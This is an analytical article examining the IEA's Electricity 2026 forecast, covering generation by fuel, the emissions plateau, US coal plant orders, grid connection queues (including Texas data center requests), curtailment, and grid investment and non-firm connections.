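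There is some reason for caution this time. China accounts for more than half of the growth, and the IEA expects China to add 320 to 360 TWh a year, after adding 360 in 2025. Chinese grid operators already ordered plants to produce less than they could in 2025, curtailing more than 5% of the country's potential wind and solar output. In its July update, the IEA still expected about 600 TWh of new solar generation in each of 2026 and 2027. Given the IEA's record, its forecast seems more likely to be too low than too high, but there is no sign yet of the next doubling.

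Renewables other than solar have to add around 450 TWh a year to meet the forecast, mostly from wind, which grows by about 10% annually. They added about 415 TWh in 2024 and about 255 TWh in 2025, when Europe had weak winds and both Europe and Eurasia had little water for hydropower. So the forecast requires every year to be slightly better than 2024. This looks harder to achieve than the forecast for solar.

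(The IEA also writes that China's increase in wind generation will exceed all the growth in wind generation "globally". That is impossible, and it presumably means the rest of the world.)

### Nuclear power and small reactors

Nuclear plants generated a record 2,850 TWh in 2025, 1.2% more than the year before. Japan restarted reactors, French plants ran well, and China and other countries opened new ones. The IEA expects nuclear output to grow 2.8% a year through 2030, more than double the 1.3% average of 2021 to 2025.

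China supplies about 40% of the increase in nuclear output. It plans to bring almost 30 GW of new reactors online in five years, which could generate about 235 TWh a year if they ran 90% of the time. China's output is forecast to rise by only about 170 TWh, probably because many of the reactors will start late in the period. India's nuclear output grows even faster, by 15% a year, from a much smaller base. Output in the United States and the EU barely changes, so their shares of the world's nuclear power fall.

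Reactors take years to build, so the forecast for 2030 depends mostly on those already under construction. Developers began building more than 12 GW in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, but most of that capacity will probably start operating after 2030. Delays are the main risk and one reason the agency now expects weaker nuclear growth in 2026, followed by catch-up growth of more than 4% in 2027.

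Companies plan to make much of each small modular reactor in a factory. A private company can finance one more easily than a full-size plant, which is why large technology companies are interested. The IEA expects the first new American ones just after 2030, so they add nothing to US supply in this forecast. They still need government support, timely design reviews, further technical work and financing. A company that orders small reactors for a data center today will need another source of power for the rest of the decade.

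### Gas grows while coal slips

The IEA forecasts that gas generation will grow by 2.6% a year, compared with about 1.4% over the past five years and less than 0.5% in 2025. It attributes this mainly to rising US demand and to Middle Eastern countries, above all Saudi Arabia, burning gas instead of oil. However, the agency's tables show Asia Pacific adding slightly more gas power by 2030 (344 TWh) than the Americas (322 TWh) or the Middle East (307 TWh).

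The Asian part of the gas forecast depends on price. The IEA assumed that new supplies of liquefied natural gas (LNG) would make the fuel cheaper for China and India. That assumption failed almost immediately, when the gas crisis of 2026 raised LNG prices.

Coal generation falls by 0.9% a year and returns to about its 2021 level by 2030. Its share drops much faster, from 34% to 27%, almost entirely because total generation grows by 18%. If coal plants produced as much in 2030 as in 2025, their share would still drop to 28%.

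### Renewables pass coal, which stays in first place

Renewables include hydropower, solar, wind and bioenergy, and together they generate 56% more electricity than coal in the forecast for 2030. Coal is still the largest single source, with 27% of the world's electricity, compared with 15% for solar, the largest renewable source. If solar kept adding 600 TWh a year after 2030 and coal kept falling at the same slow pace, solar would pass coal around 2037.

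The IEA and Ember disagree on whether renewables generated more electricity than coal in 2025. In February the IEA estimated that renewables were 26 TWh behind, a gap of about 0.2%, and expected them to overtake coal in 2026. Ember estimates that they were already 254 TWh ahead in 2025. The disagreement comes from coal, where the two estimates differ by nearly 3%. Their estimates for renewables are almost identical, at about 10,730 TWh.

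### The odd year of 2025

In recent years, coal power has usually grown in China and India and shrunk in the United States and Europe. In 2025, it fell in China and India simultaneously for the first time in five decades, and it rose by 13% in the United States.

In China, solar generation grew by more than 40% and wind by around 12%, while demand grew more slowly than in 2024. The IEA first estimated that coal power there fell by around 1% and later put the decline at 1.4%. India's renewable output rose by a record 82 TWh, or 20%, and its coal power fell by 3.2%.

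US utilities moved the other way because gas cost more than in 2024, demand was strong and fewer coal plants closed. Gas generation fell by 3.6% even though total demand rose. In the EU, solar output grew by 22%, but hydropower fell by around 13% and wind by 2.6%, so gas plants produced about 8% more. EU coal power declined by 6%, after falling by more than 20% a year in 2023 and 2024.

The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) revised the world figures slightly.

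| 2025 | IEA, February | IEA, *Global Energy Review* | Ember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in coal power | −0.3% | about −0.5% | −0.6% |
| Increase in solar power | 620 TWh | about 600 TWh | 636 TWh |
| Growth of renewables | 8.9% | about 8.5% | – |
| Renewables' share | 33.5% | 34% | 33.8% |
| Coal's share | 33.6% | 34% | 33.0% |

The revisions don't change the main trends. Coal power fell slightly, for the first time since 2020 and the first time outside a crisis since 2015, while renewables and nuclear together reached 43% of generation.

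India's decline is a weaker guide to future years than China's. If Indian demand had grown by its usual 6% instead of 1.4%, the country would have needed about 70 TWh more electricity. Ember estimates that India's fossil generation fell by 52 TWh, so in a normal year it would probably have risen. The heavy monsoon also filled India's reservoirs, and hydropower output rose by 14%. In China, coal power fell even though demand grew by 5.1%, slightly more than the IEA expects for the rest of the decade.

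### American coal plants that stay open

The IEA expects US coal power to resume its decline and fall by 6.3% a year through 2030. It warns that this depends heavily on how many plants close, and the federal government has been delaying closures.

The government's main tool is an emergency order, which lasts about three months and can be renewed by the Energy Secretary. The 64-year-old J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close in 2025. It received its seventh order in November 2026, two months after a federal appeals court set aside earlier ones as unlawful (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, Associated Press). The department disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* that the plant's owner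 has spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

The Department of Energy issued a similar order for a coal unit in Orlando on 30 November. Its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) reports that more than 17 GW of coal capacity stayed online in 2025 instead of closing. If all of it ran half the time, it would generate about 75 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of US coal power.

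However, a plant that stays open doesn't have to run much. The EIA expects US coal power to fall by 8% in 2026, slightly faster than the IEA's average for the decade (Fazal, 2026, *U.S. Coal Power Drops 8% in 2026 as CO2 Emissions Fall 1.7%*). In October the EIA forecast that coal's share of US generation would fall from 17% in 2025 to 15% in 2027. It also expected US gas prices to fall, and high gas prices were a large part of why coal rebounded in 2025. So far the orders have slowed plant closures but have not stopped the decline in coal use.

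### Different fuels in different regions

This table shows the changes the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030, with generation in TWh and emissions in millions of tonnes of CO2.

| | Coal | Gas | Renewables | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | +14 | +344 | +3,517 | +149 |
| Americas | −265 | +322 | +687 | −154 |
| Europe | −220 | −187 | +808 | −288 |
| Middle East | −1 | +307 | +128 | +2 |
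| Eurasia | −5 | +87 | +51 | +33 |
| Africa | +2 | +54 | +135 | +17 |
| World | −476 | +926 | +5,325 | −242 |

Europe and the Americas account for the whole decline in coal power. Coal power hardly changes in Asia Pacific, where plants burn more than 80% of the coal used for electricity worldwide.

The IEA expects low-emissions sources to meet all of China's new demand, with solar alone covering around 60% of it. Wind grows by 13% a year and nuclear power by nearly 6%. Coal power stays about level or falls slightly, but slightly faster demand growth could change that. If Chinese demand grew one percentage point faster in a single year and coal plants met the difference, they would generate about 105 TWh more, raising the world's power sector emissions by about 0.7%.

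In India, solar meets around half of the growth in demand and coal a quarter. Coal power rises by about 2.5% a year, but its share of generation falls from 70% to 60%.

Southeast Asia relies much more on fossil fuels. Coal meets more than 35% of its new demand and gas close to 35%, while solar meets only 15%, or 65 TWh. Its power plants now emit 640 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, less than India's 695. By 2030, India's figure is forecast to fall to 585 and Southeast Asia's to 615, which would be the highest of any region in the forecast.

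In the EU, renewables cover all the growth in demand and also replace fossil fuels. Their share rises from 48% to 63%, and wind becomes the largest source. Coal power falls by 16% a year and gas by close to 6%. The EU's emissions would have to fall by 11% a year, compared with 2.2% in 2025. Demand growth below the IEA's forecast looks likely and would make this easier.

Gas leads in the United States, growing by 3% a year, with solar second. Solar's share rises only from 7% to 11%, a smaller gain than in the other large economies. The latest American forecasts look different. The EIA expects renewables to meet most of the growth in demand and to supply almost a quarter of consumption in 2027, as Walton (2026), in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*, reported in November. It has gas slipping from 40% of generation to 39% over two years, so gas output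 would rise by perhaps 1% in total instead of the 6% that the IEA's average implies. (The shares are rounded, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.)

Gas could still catch up later in the decade. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) found that planned American gas plants would now generate about as much electricity as planned solar and wind farms. Taylor and Reolfi work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for cleaner energy, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the revival of gas. They also note that a shortage of gas turbines could delay these plants.

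### Why emissions stay flat

Electricity 2026 forecasts that low-emissions sources will provide half of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 42%. Fossil fuels and waste would still generate about as much as before, 18,500 TWh in 2030 compared with 18,400 in 2025, and their share would shrink because total generation grows. Emissions would therefore change little, falling from 13,886 to 13,644 million tonnes because gas replaces some of the coal and oil.

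The IEA expects carbon intensity, the average amount of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour, to fall by 17%, from 435 grams to 360. Generation is expected to rise by 18%, so total emissions would barely change. Over the past decade, intensity fell by 14% but generation grew by about 31%, so emissions rose by 13%.

Generation is forecast to grow by 3.4% a year and emissions intensity to fall by 3.7% a year. Intensity therefore has to fall faster than it did in 2024 (2.6%) or 2025 (3%). If it kept falling at the 2025 rate, emissions would rise by almost 2% by 2030.

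Europe's planned cut of 288 million tonnes is larger than the whole world's decline of 242 million. Outside Europe, emissions rise slightly.

### What would break the plateau

A coal plant typically emits about 0.97 million tonnes of CO2 per TWh and a gas plant about 0.42. These values, with 0.7 for oil and the other fuels, reproduce the IEA's totals for 2025 and 2030 to within half a percent, so they are good enough for a rough test. If coal and gas plants each supply half of any shortfall, each TWh of the shortfall adds about 0.7 million tonnes.

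On that basis, an extra 350 TWh of fossil generation in 2030 would bring emissions back to their 2025 level. Demand growth of just under 3.8% a year would be enough to cause this. The threshold would be 3.7% if coal plants met all the extra demand, and 3.9% if gas plants did.

| Change from the forecast | Emissions in 2030 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | −1.7% |
| US coal power stays at its 2025 level and replaces gas | about −1% |
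| Demand grows by 3.8% a year | about 0 |
| Solar adds 70 TWh a year less than forecast | about 0 |
| Solar adds 450 TWh a year, as in 2024 | +2% |
| Demand grows by 4.1% a year | +3% |
| Chinese industry uses 400 TWh less, all of it from coal | −5% |

If solar grew only about 12% less than forecast, emissions would not fall. Delayed coal closures in the United States matter less, because even if US coal power never declined, world emissions in 2030 would still be slightly below their 2025 level.

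Emissions could rise by 1% or 2% over five years and still fairly be described as a "plateau", since the change would look flat on most charts. The IEA's more specific forecast of a small decline is much less secure. In July it already expected emissions to rise by 1% in 2026, as the gas crisis pushed some countries back to coal. Emissions could also be lower than forecast, since Chinese factories might need less power than the IEA assumes (last row of the table).

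### Does growth need more coal, gas and nuclear power?

The main argument for more coal, gas and nuclear plants is that they can supply power when the sun isn't shining and the wind is weak. Yearly totals don't show whether there is enough power in those hours. In 2025, German wind and solar plants produced 3% of the country's load at 5:45 p.m. on 15 January and 123% on the afternoon of 29 June. Batteries can cover some of the shortfalls, but a country also needs plants that can run for days in winter.

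The US Department of Energy cites a winter storm in early 2026, when the coal unit in Orlando generated about 66,000 megawatt-hours in a week, an average of nearly 400 MW. That shows the unit was useful, but not that there would have been an outage without it. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that the Campbell plant in Michigan ever prevented an outage.

Better evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026) reports that the auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable supply. More solar farms would do little to relieve a shortage on winter evenings.

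Bad weather can also reduce renewable output for months. The IEA estimates that European hydropower plants would have generated 75 TWh more in 2025 with as much water as in 2024. Fossil fuel plants filled most of the gap.

The opposing case rests on what happened in 2025. Ember calculates that low-carbon generation grew by 887 TWh while demand grew by 849. Solar alone covered 75% of the increase in demand, and solar and wind together covered 99%. Fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2%. The IEA also found that clean generation grew by more than demand, and Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports the same from the Energy Institute's annual statistics. (Ember works with the Energy Institute on those statistics, so they may not be a fully independent check.)

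Fossil generation has fallen before, but usually because of a recession or another temporary shock. According to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026), Ember considers this 0.2% decline the first caused by a structural shift to clean power. That explanation fits China well and India less well. The decline is also so small that one hot summer or a later data revision could erase it.

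The two cases are partly about different things, because a utility can keep a coal or gas plant for the hours when supply is tightest and still burn less fuel over the year, as US utilities are doing with coal plants in 2026. For yearly generation, the evidence favors clean supply, but only if it grows by more each year. Renewables and nuclear power added about 910 TWh in 2025. If they added no more than that each year, and demand grew as the IEA expects, fossil fuel generation would have to rise by about 265 TWh a year, and emissions in 2030 would be about 5% higher than in 2025.

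## What is waiting in the grid connection queues

New wind farms can't supply electricity, and most new data centers can't start up, until a grid operator connects them. The IEA counts 2,500 GW of projects in connection queues worldwide. Nearly all of that capacity is renewables and batteries, and about 6% is data centers.

Developers will never build many of the projects in the queues, and some requests are duplicates, so the length of a queue is a poor measure of how much grid capacity is missing. Curtailment of wind and solar power is better evidence because operators can measure it. Curtailment has been rising in several countries.

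### From application to electricity

A developer first sends the grid operator a request with the project's location, size and technology. The operator then runs a series of impact studies. Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and check, for example, whether a line would overload if a neighboring line failed on a hot afternoon. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025), a yearly survey of American queues, the studies determine what new equipment the grid needs and assign its cost.

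A developer who accepts the cost signs a connection agreement with the grid company. The developer then builds the project while the grid company builds any new lines and transformers. Finally, the operator gives permission to energize the connection, and power starts to flow.

In the United States, the median time from connection request to agreement was well over three years in 2025. Reaching commercial operation took more than five years in the regions with data, according to the American Public Power Association's account of the laboratory's July 2026 results.

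The studies cause much of the delay. The American process dates from 2003, when developers built fewer and larger plants, according to *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025), a presentation from the same laboratory. Under the traditional method, engineers study requests one at a time and have to assume which earlier projects will be built. If one of those projects drops out, the results for later requests may be wrong, and the engineers have to repeat the studies.

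ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* reports that study results for data centers in Texas went out of date as more projects joined, and that a system built for 40 to 50 projects received 225 requests in 2025. Texas RE's *Large Load Development*, from the organization that oversees grid reliability in the region, also attributes delays and uncertainty to studying projects one by one. In June 2026, the state approved a switch to studying them in groups.

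Even with faster studies, new grid infrastructure would still have to be built. According to the IEA, planning and building it takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 5 years for a wind or solar farm and 1 to 3 years for a data center. Prices of key grid components have also nearly doubled in five years.

### Why developers withdraw

Upgrade costs can start a chain of withdrawals. Suppose three solar farms need a new substation that costs $90 million, and each developer has to pay $30 million. If one developer can't find a buyer for its electricity and leaves the queue, the other two shares rise to $45 million each after a new study. If that makes a second project unprofitable and it leaves, the last developer would have to pay the full $90 million and would probably leave too. The IEA says American developers often withdraw when a repeated study changes the required upgrades or the connection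 date.

Developers also need land, permits, equipment, customers and loans, and a project can fail for lack of any of them. American developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*, from the company that supplies the laboratory's data, reports that the largest withdrawals came in the second half of the year. It cites a new tax law that phased out credits for renewables sooner, and decision deadlines for very large groups of projects in the central United States. At least some developers therefore withdrew because of the tax change, regardless of the state of the grid.

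Even a signed agreement is no guarantee. More than 40% of American projects that get that far still withdraw.

### What the 2,500 GW contains

The IEA counts at least 1,700 GW of renewables, more than 600 GW of batteries and at least 150 GW of data centers. These minimums add up to 2,450 GW, which is consistent with the total of more than 2,500 GW. Factories and electric vehicle charging stations are also waiting, but the agency gives no separate figures for them. The total doesn't include gas or nuclear plants.

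All three figures cover only projects at "advanced stages", meaning they are late in the process or the operator is reviewing them. The IEA leaves out early-stage requests and those it considers unlikely to materialize. These exclusions are large, since the American queue alone had 749 GW of storage at the end of 2025, more than the IEA's minimum for the entire world.

Data centers' share of about 6% understates how much electricity they would use. If 150 GW of data centers ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 1,050 TWh a year. If the 1,700 GW of renewables averaged 20% of capacity, they would generate about 3,000 TWh a year. The data centers would use about a third of what the renewable projects generated, despite having less than a tenth of their capacity.

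The laboratory's latest figures for the United States cover every stage of the process, and they include gas.

| | In the US queue at the end of 2025 (GW) | Change during 2025 | Share with a draft or signed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 | −19% | 32% |
| Storage | 749 | −16% | 22% |
| Gas | 253 | +86% | 18% |
| Wind | 220 | −19% | 33% |
| All projects | 2,061 | −10% | 26% |

The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. In 2025 it shrank by about 230 GW despite the 750 GW of withdrawals, so developers must have filed more than 500 GW of new requests.

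A newer count, S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026), found 1,740 GW in June 2026. Its coverage of utilities differs from the laboratory's, so the 321 GW gap doesn't mean the queue shrank by that much in six months. Proposed gas capacity rose nearly 68% in a year, largely because of data centers.

California's connection queue halved from 363 to 182 GW, while the queue at SPP, which runs the grid in a group of central states, grew from 131 GW in 2023 to 172 GW in 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). A queue can shrink because the operator has removed speculative requests, or because the loss of a tax credit has led developers to give up on useful projects.

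### Why companies file requests they don't need

Phantom projects fill the queues partly because a company that can't predict where it will get power first has good reason to file duplicate requests. Suppose it needs one 500 MW data center, and each site has a 30% chance of getting an affordable connection on time. If the outcomes are independent, filing requests at five sites raises its chance of at least one success to 83%. The extra requests cost little compared with a year's delay to a data center full of expensive chips.

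The queues then contain 2,500 MW of requests for a 500 MW data center. If every company did the same and built the one data center it wanted, only 20% of requests would lead to a data center. A low completion rate is therefore not evidence that demand for data centers is weak.

Some developers ask for more capacity than they need or keep a place in the queue for a stalled project. Others have no customer yet and hope that a site with a grid connection will attract one. This delays other applicants, because the operator has to study the requests and may reserve capacity for them. It also means that grid planners can't tell how many lines to build.

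The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that joining the Texas queue required little more than an information form. In Germany, network operators received 9,710 applications for large batteries in 2024 alone, totaling around 400 GW, or two-thirds of the IEA's minimum for advanced battery projects worldwide. The operators warn that a significant portion are phantom applications. Amprion, one of the country's transmission companies, has introduced a €50,000 processing fee and reports that developers are no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue.

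### How many requests become real projects

Estimates of how many requests are real range from 8% to about 40%, but they measure different things.

| | Share of requests | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| US batteries, requests from 2000–2019 | 8% of projects | Built by the end of 2024 |
| US power plants and storage, requests from 2000–2020 | 13% of capacity | Built by the end of 2025 |
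| US data centers | about 20% | Expected in the short to medium term |
| Australian data centers | 8 of 44 GW (18%) | Likely to enter service |
| Brazilian data centers | 6 of 26 GW (23%) | Under review or at a late stage |
| Texas large loads, July 2026 | 205 of about 500 GW (41%) | Eligible for a group study |

Only the first two rows cover completed projects. The 8% for batteries is probably too low for today's applicants, because large batteries were much more expensive for most of those two decades. Some of the later applicants also had only five years to finish, about as long as a typical project needs. In the broader group, 75% of capacity had been withdrawn and the remaining 12% was still undecided.

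The IEA bases its 20% figure for American data centers on reports from utilities. Its chart of nine large utilities separates requests that are late-stage or under review from those that are early or unlikely, so the 20% probably depends more on that classification than on a count of completed data centers. The consultancy Oxford Economics made the Australian estimate for Amazon Web Services, which competes with other applicants for connections and would benefit if regulators removed weaker requests. Still, the estimates for three countries are similar.

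None of these rates applies directly to the world total of 2,500 GW, because the IEA has already excluded the weakest requests. The rate at which American projects withdraw after signing an agreement is a better comparison. If at least 40% of the world's advanced projects also failed, developers would build at most 1,500 GW. The real figure could well be lower, since many of those projects haven't signed an agreement yet.

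The IEA's demand forecast also implies that part of the queue won't be running by 2030. The agency expects data centers to add 465 TWh of annual demand by then, which would take 66 GW of capacity running at 80% or 106 GW running at 50%. It counts at least 150 GW of advanced data center projects in the queue.

A queue therefore measures how many options developers want to keep open at the current price of applying. The laboratory calls its data a general indicator of developers' activity, and the data can support about that much. Changes in the queue can still be informative. Requests to connect gas plants nearly doubled in 2025, so developers clearly see a new market, even if they never build most of the plants.

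### The Texas queue

The large-load queue in Texas has grown faster than any company could build data centers. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of the state, had requests for 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In June 2026 the total was about 474 GW, some 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators. If those data centers ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 3,000 TWh a year, three times what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030.

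Most of these requests are at an early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that in April, 321 of 446 GW had no studies, 94 GW were under review and only 5.9 GW were using power. By late July, about 205 GW qualified for Batch Zero, the state's first group study, and another 274 GW had no qualifying study. Utility Dive reported that at Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, 44 GW of the nearly 300 GW pipeline qualified.

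The 205 GW in Texas alone is more than the 150 GW that the IEA counted worldwide for 2025. The IEA's figure is a minimum, the Texas queue has grown since, and ERCOT may have admitted projects that the IEA wouldn't call advanced. Qualifying for the study doesn't guarantee that a project will be connected or built.

Customers with permission to draw power often use much less than their approved capacity. In ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (March 2026), large loads had approval to energize 9,042 MW, but their individual peaks in the latest month added up to only 3,883 MW, or 43%. (The update dates that month to March 2025, probably by mistake.) Some of the sites had not opened, and data centers usually take time to fill with servers.

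The audit that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August should provide better information. It covers 250 to 300 projects that would need about 200 GW (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). ERCOT already planned to ask a sample of developers for evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements and customer contracts. The audit report is due on 10 December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

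### Is a fifth of data center construction at risk of delay?

The IEA writes that grid congestion puts one-fifth of the world's data center construction at risk of delay. The estimate appears to come from *Energy and AI*, which the agency published in April 2025, before that year's surge in investment and most of the growth in the Texas queue. *Electricity 2026* doesn't explain how the IEA calculated it.

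It is plausible that a fifth of planned data center construction could be delayed, because a data center can be ready years before the lines it needs. But nobody can check that figure against the queues, which include requests for projects that will never be built. If a company files a duplicate request and then builds its data center elsewhere, the request can wait six years without delaying any construction. Shortages of memory chips or transformers may also hold up a data center before its grid connection does, and some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power.

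Political decisions can cause delays too. The first large data centers in line in Texas can't move forward until mid-December because of Governor Abbott's data center audit, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports that the research company BloombergNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand, about a third of the IEA's 150 GW.

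Delays in connecting data centers to the grid would have little effect on world electricity demand. If a fifth of the growth in data centers' consumption were delayed past 2030, demand that year would be 93 TWh lower, and average growth would still be about 3.5% a year. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because the IEA already cites scarce grid connections as one reason it barely raised its forecast for data centers. A delay of several years would matter far more to the companies involved and to the regions that expect their investment.

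### Power that the grid can't carry

When a line is full, the grid operator has to reduce generation on one side of it and often increases it on the other. Britain, for example, has many wind farms in Scotland and most of its customers in England. On a windy night the operator may have to turn down Scottish wind farms and run a gas plant farther south, which raises emissions even though enough clean power was available.

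| Share of potential output curtailed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, onshore wind | 6% | 8% | 8.5% | – |
| Chile, wind and solar | – | – | 15% | – |
| Germany, wind | above 5% | above 5% | above 5% | – |
| Germany, solar | – | – | 2% | – |
| China, wind | – | 2.7% | 4.1% | above 5% |
| China, solar | – | 2% | 3.2% | above 5% |

Chile's curtailment rate was its highest since at least 2017. China's figures for 2025 are preliminary, but they matter most because of the country's size. China's solar farms generated roughly 1,200 TWh that year, so a 5% curtailment rate means they could have produced over 60 TWh more. That is nearly as much as the growth in all data centers' electricity use in 2025.

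These figures exclude plants that shut down because prices were too low, but they can include reductions that congestion didn't cause. The IEA counts any reduction for "network or system reasons", and an operator may also curtail solar farms to keep the whole system stable. The figures also don't cover customers who are waiting for a connection.

Some curtailment is also worth accepting. A line big enough to carry a solar region's highest output of the year would have spare capacity almost all the time, and the IEA warns that keeping curtailment close to zero can raise the cost of the whole system. An operator can shorten its queue by connecting plants before the grid is ready for all their output, but this increases curtailment. A country with a short queue may therefore have as much congestion as one with a long queue.

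## The grid investment gap and faster ways to connect projects

The IEA estimates that yearly grid spending has to rise from $400 billion to around $600 billion to meet the demand it forecasts for 2030. Spending has already jumped since that estimate, though partly because prices rose. New lines still take 5 to 15 years to plan and build, so the agency also looked for ways to fit more projects onto existing lines. It thinks flexible contracts and better equipment could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the projects waiting to connect. That estimate is rough, and some of the upgrades it includes would take four to seven years.

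### From $400 billion to $600 billion

The world spent nearly $450 billion on grids in 2025, $45 billion more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026). The $400 billion in *Electricity 2026* was therefore closer to the 2024 level. For 2026 the agency expects grid spending to approach $550 billion, up nearly 20%, as it announced in the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026). (The investment report also gives the growth rate as 17%, which would make about $525 billion.)

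Investment of $550 billion would close three-quarters of the $200 billion gap four years early. The IEA still considers investment too low, partly because the money buys less than it used to. If equipment makes up half the cost of a grid project and equipment prices double while other costs stay the same, the project costs 50% more, so $600 billion builds only as much as $400 billion did before. Component prices have almost doubled in five years, so total spending is a poor measure of how many lines and substations companies are building.

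The IEA's target has also hardly changed since 2023, when *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link* called for grid investment to double to more than $600 billion a year by 2030. *Electricity 2026* gives almost the same figure and doesn't say what equipment prices it assumes. In the agency's newer scenarios, grid investment rises by another 30% to 70% between 2026 and 2035, to between $715 billion and $935 billion a year. Even if investment reaches $600 billion in 2027, it probably won't have caught up with what grids need.

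Some of the jump in 2026 comes from China's State Grid Corporation bringing forward projects planned for 2027 and 2028. The company has approval to invest $100 billion in 2026, more than the $91 billion India plans to invest in transmission by 2035–36, although India's electricity demand is growing faster. Europe, the United States and China accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth in grid investment from 2023 to 2025.

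### Transformers, cables and permits

Power passes through a transformer each time it moves between a high-voltage line and a lower-voltage one, so almost every grid project needs transformers. The largest are heavy, specialized machines with cores of grain-oriented electrical steel, which loses little energy as the magnetic field inside it reverses direction. The IEA's reasons for higher prices include this steel, copper, aluminum, a shortage of skilled workers and too few factories.

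An IEA survey of industry leaders found that buyers now wait two to three years for cables and up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021. Direct current cables, which companies often use over long distances, can take more than five years. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* also reports that, after adjusting for inflation, cable costs have nearly doubled since 2019, while transformer prices have risen by around 75%.

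Manufacturers are expanding, and their capital spending in the first three quarters of 2025 was 12% higher than a year earlier. The IEA warns that new factories will take time and that manufacturers aren't sure how long the extra demand will last. Utilities increasingly sign agreements that reserve equipment for several years of projects. This gives manufacturers more certainty but probably lengthens the wait for small utilities that buy one transformer at a time.

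Permitting is still the main cause of delays to transmission projects, particularly in advanced economies. A grid company can order transformers while it waits for permits, so the two waits partly overlap. If a line needs eight years of permitting, cutting transformer delivery times from four years to two won't make it open any sooner.

### The estimate of 1,200 to 1,600 GW

Many lines have spare capacity outside peak hours, and the IEA estimates that using them better could make room for about half to two-thirds of the projects in the queues. Non-firm connections, which let the operator limit a user's power at certain times, would contribute 750 to 900 GW, and upgrades to existing lines and substations another 450 to 700 GW.

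For non-firm connections, the IEA started from public statements by grid operators, regulators and governments in markets that already use such connections, and accounted for congestion and other features of each power system. For the upgrades, it reviewed papers and case studies on how much capacity each technology had added. It then extended both estimates to whole regions, using data such as the length and voltage of lines, the type of wire, and average and peak demand.

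In its notes, the agency calls the result a high-level estimate that can differ from what a study of a specific project would find. The agency didn't check whether voltage would stay within safe limits, whether substations have room, or whether circuit breakers could interrupt the larger fault currents that come with connecting more generators. It also didn't account for when each project would produce or use power. Most of these checks could lower the estimate but not raise it.

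The IEA also adds its two ranges together, which assumes that flexible contracts and new equipment never free up the same capacity. Some overlap seems likely, because both use hours when a line could safely carry more power.

A rough comparison with France suggests that the IEA's figure of 750 to 900 GW is not outlandish. The transmission company RTE estimates that one type of non-firm contract freed up 18 GW in France in four years. France generates a little under 2% of the world's electricity, so similar success everywhere would free up around 1,000 GW. Reaching the IEA's figure would still require most of the world to do almost as well as France has since 2021.

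Some projects in the queues will also never be built, even if the grid has room for them. The IEA's investment report counts almost 600 GW of queued renewables in late-stage development. The other 1,100 GW or so that *Electricity 2026* calls "advanced" must still be under review, and developers will abandon some of it.

The February edition gave two ranges for non-firm connections. The executive summary and the start of the grid chapter had 750 to 900 GW, but a later sentence in the chapter had 660 to 860 GW. The lower range would bring the total to 1,110 to 1,560 GW, which doesn't match the headline figure, so it may have been left over from a draft. A copy of the report circulating by July 2026 has 750 to 900 GW in that sentence too. The IEA evidently corrected it, but the newer copy still has the February date and no correction notice.

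### Connecting before the grid is ready

With a traditional, firm connection, a customer can use or supply power up to a fixed limit whenever it likes. The operator has to be sure that the lines can cope even in the worst hours of the year, so a few bad hours can keep a project waiting for years. A non-firm connection typically works like this:

1. The operator studies the request and finds that a local line would overload in, say, 300 hours a year.
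2. It offers the developer a choice between waiting for a bigger line and connecting now with limits during those hours.
3. The contract defines the limits. They can be fixed in advance, such as a lower maximum at certain times of day, or change with conditions on the grid.
4. When the line is full, the operator cuts users with non-firm contracts first, usually without compensation. It normally cuts firm customers only if that isn't enough.
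5. The operator can lift the limits once the bigger line is ready. Under EU rules, they can also be permanent if a bigger line wouldn't be worth its cost.

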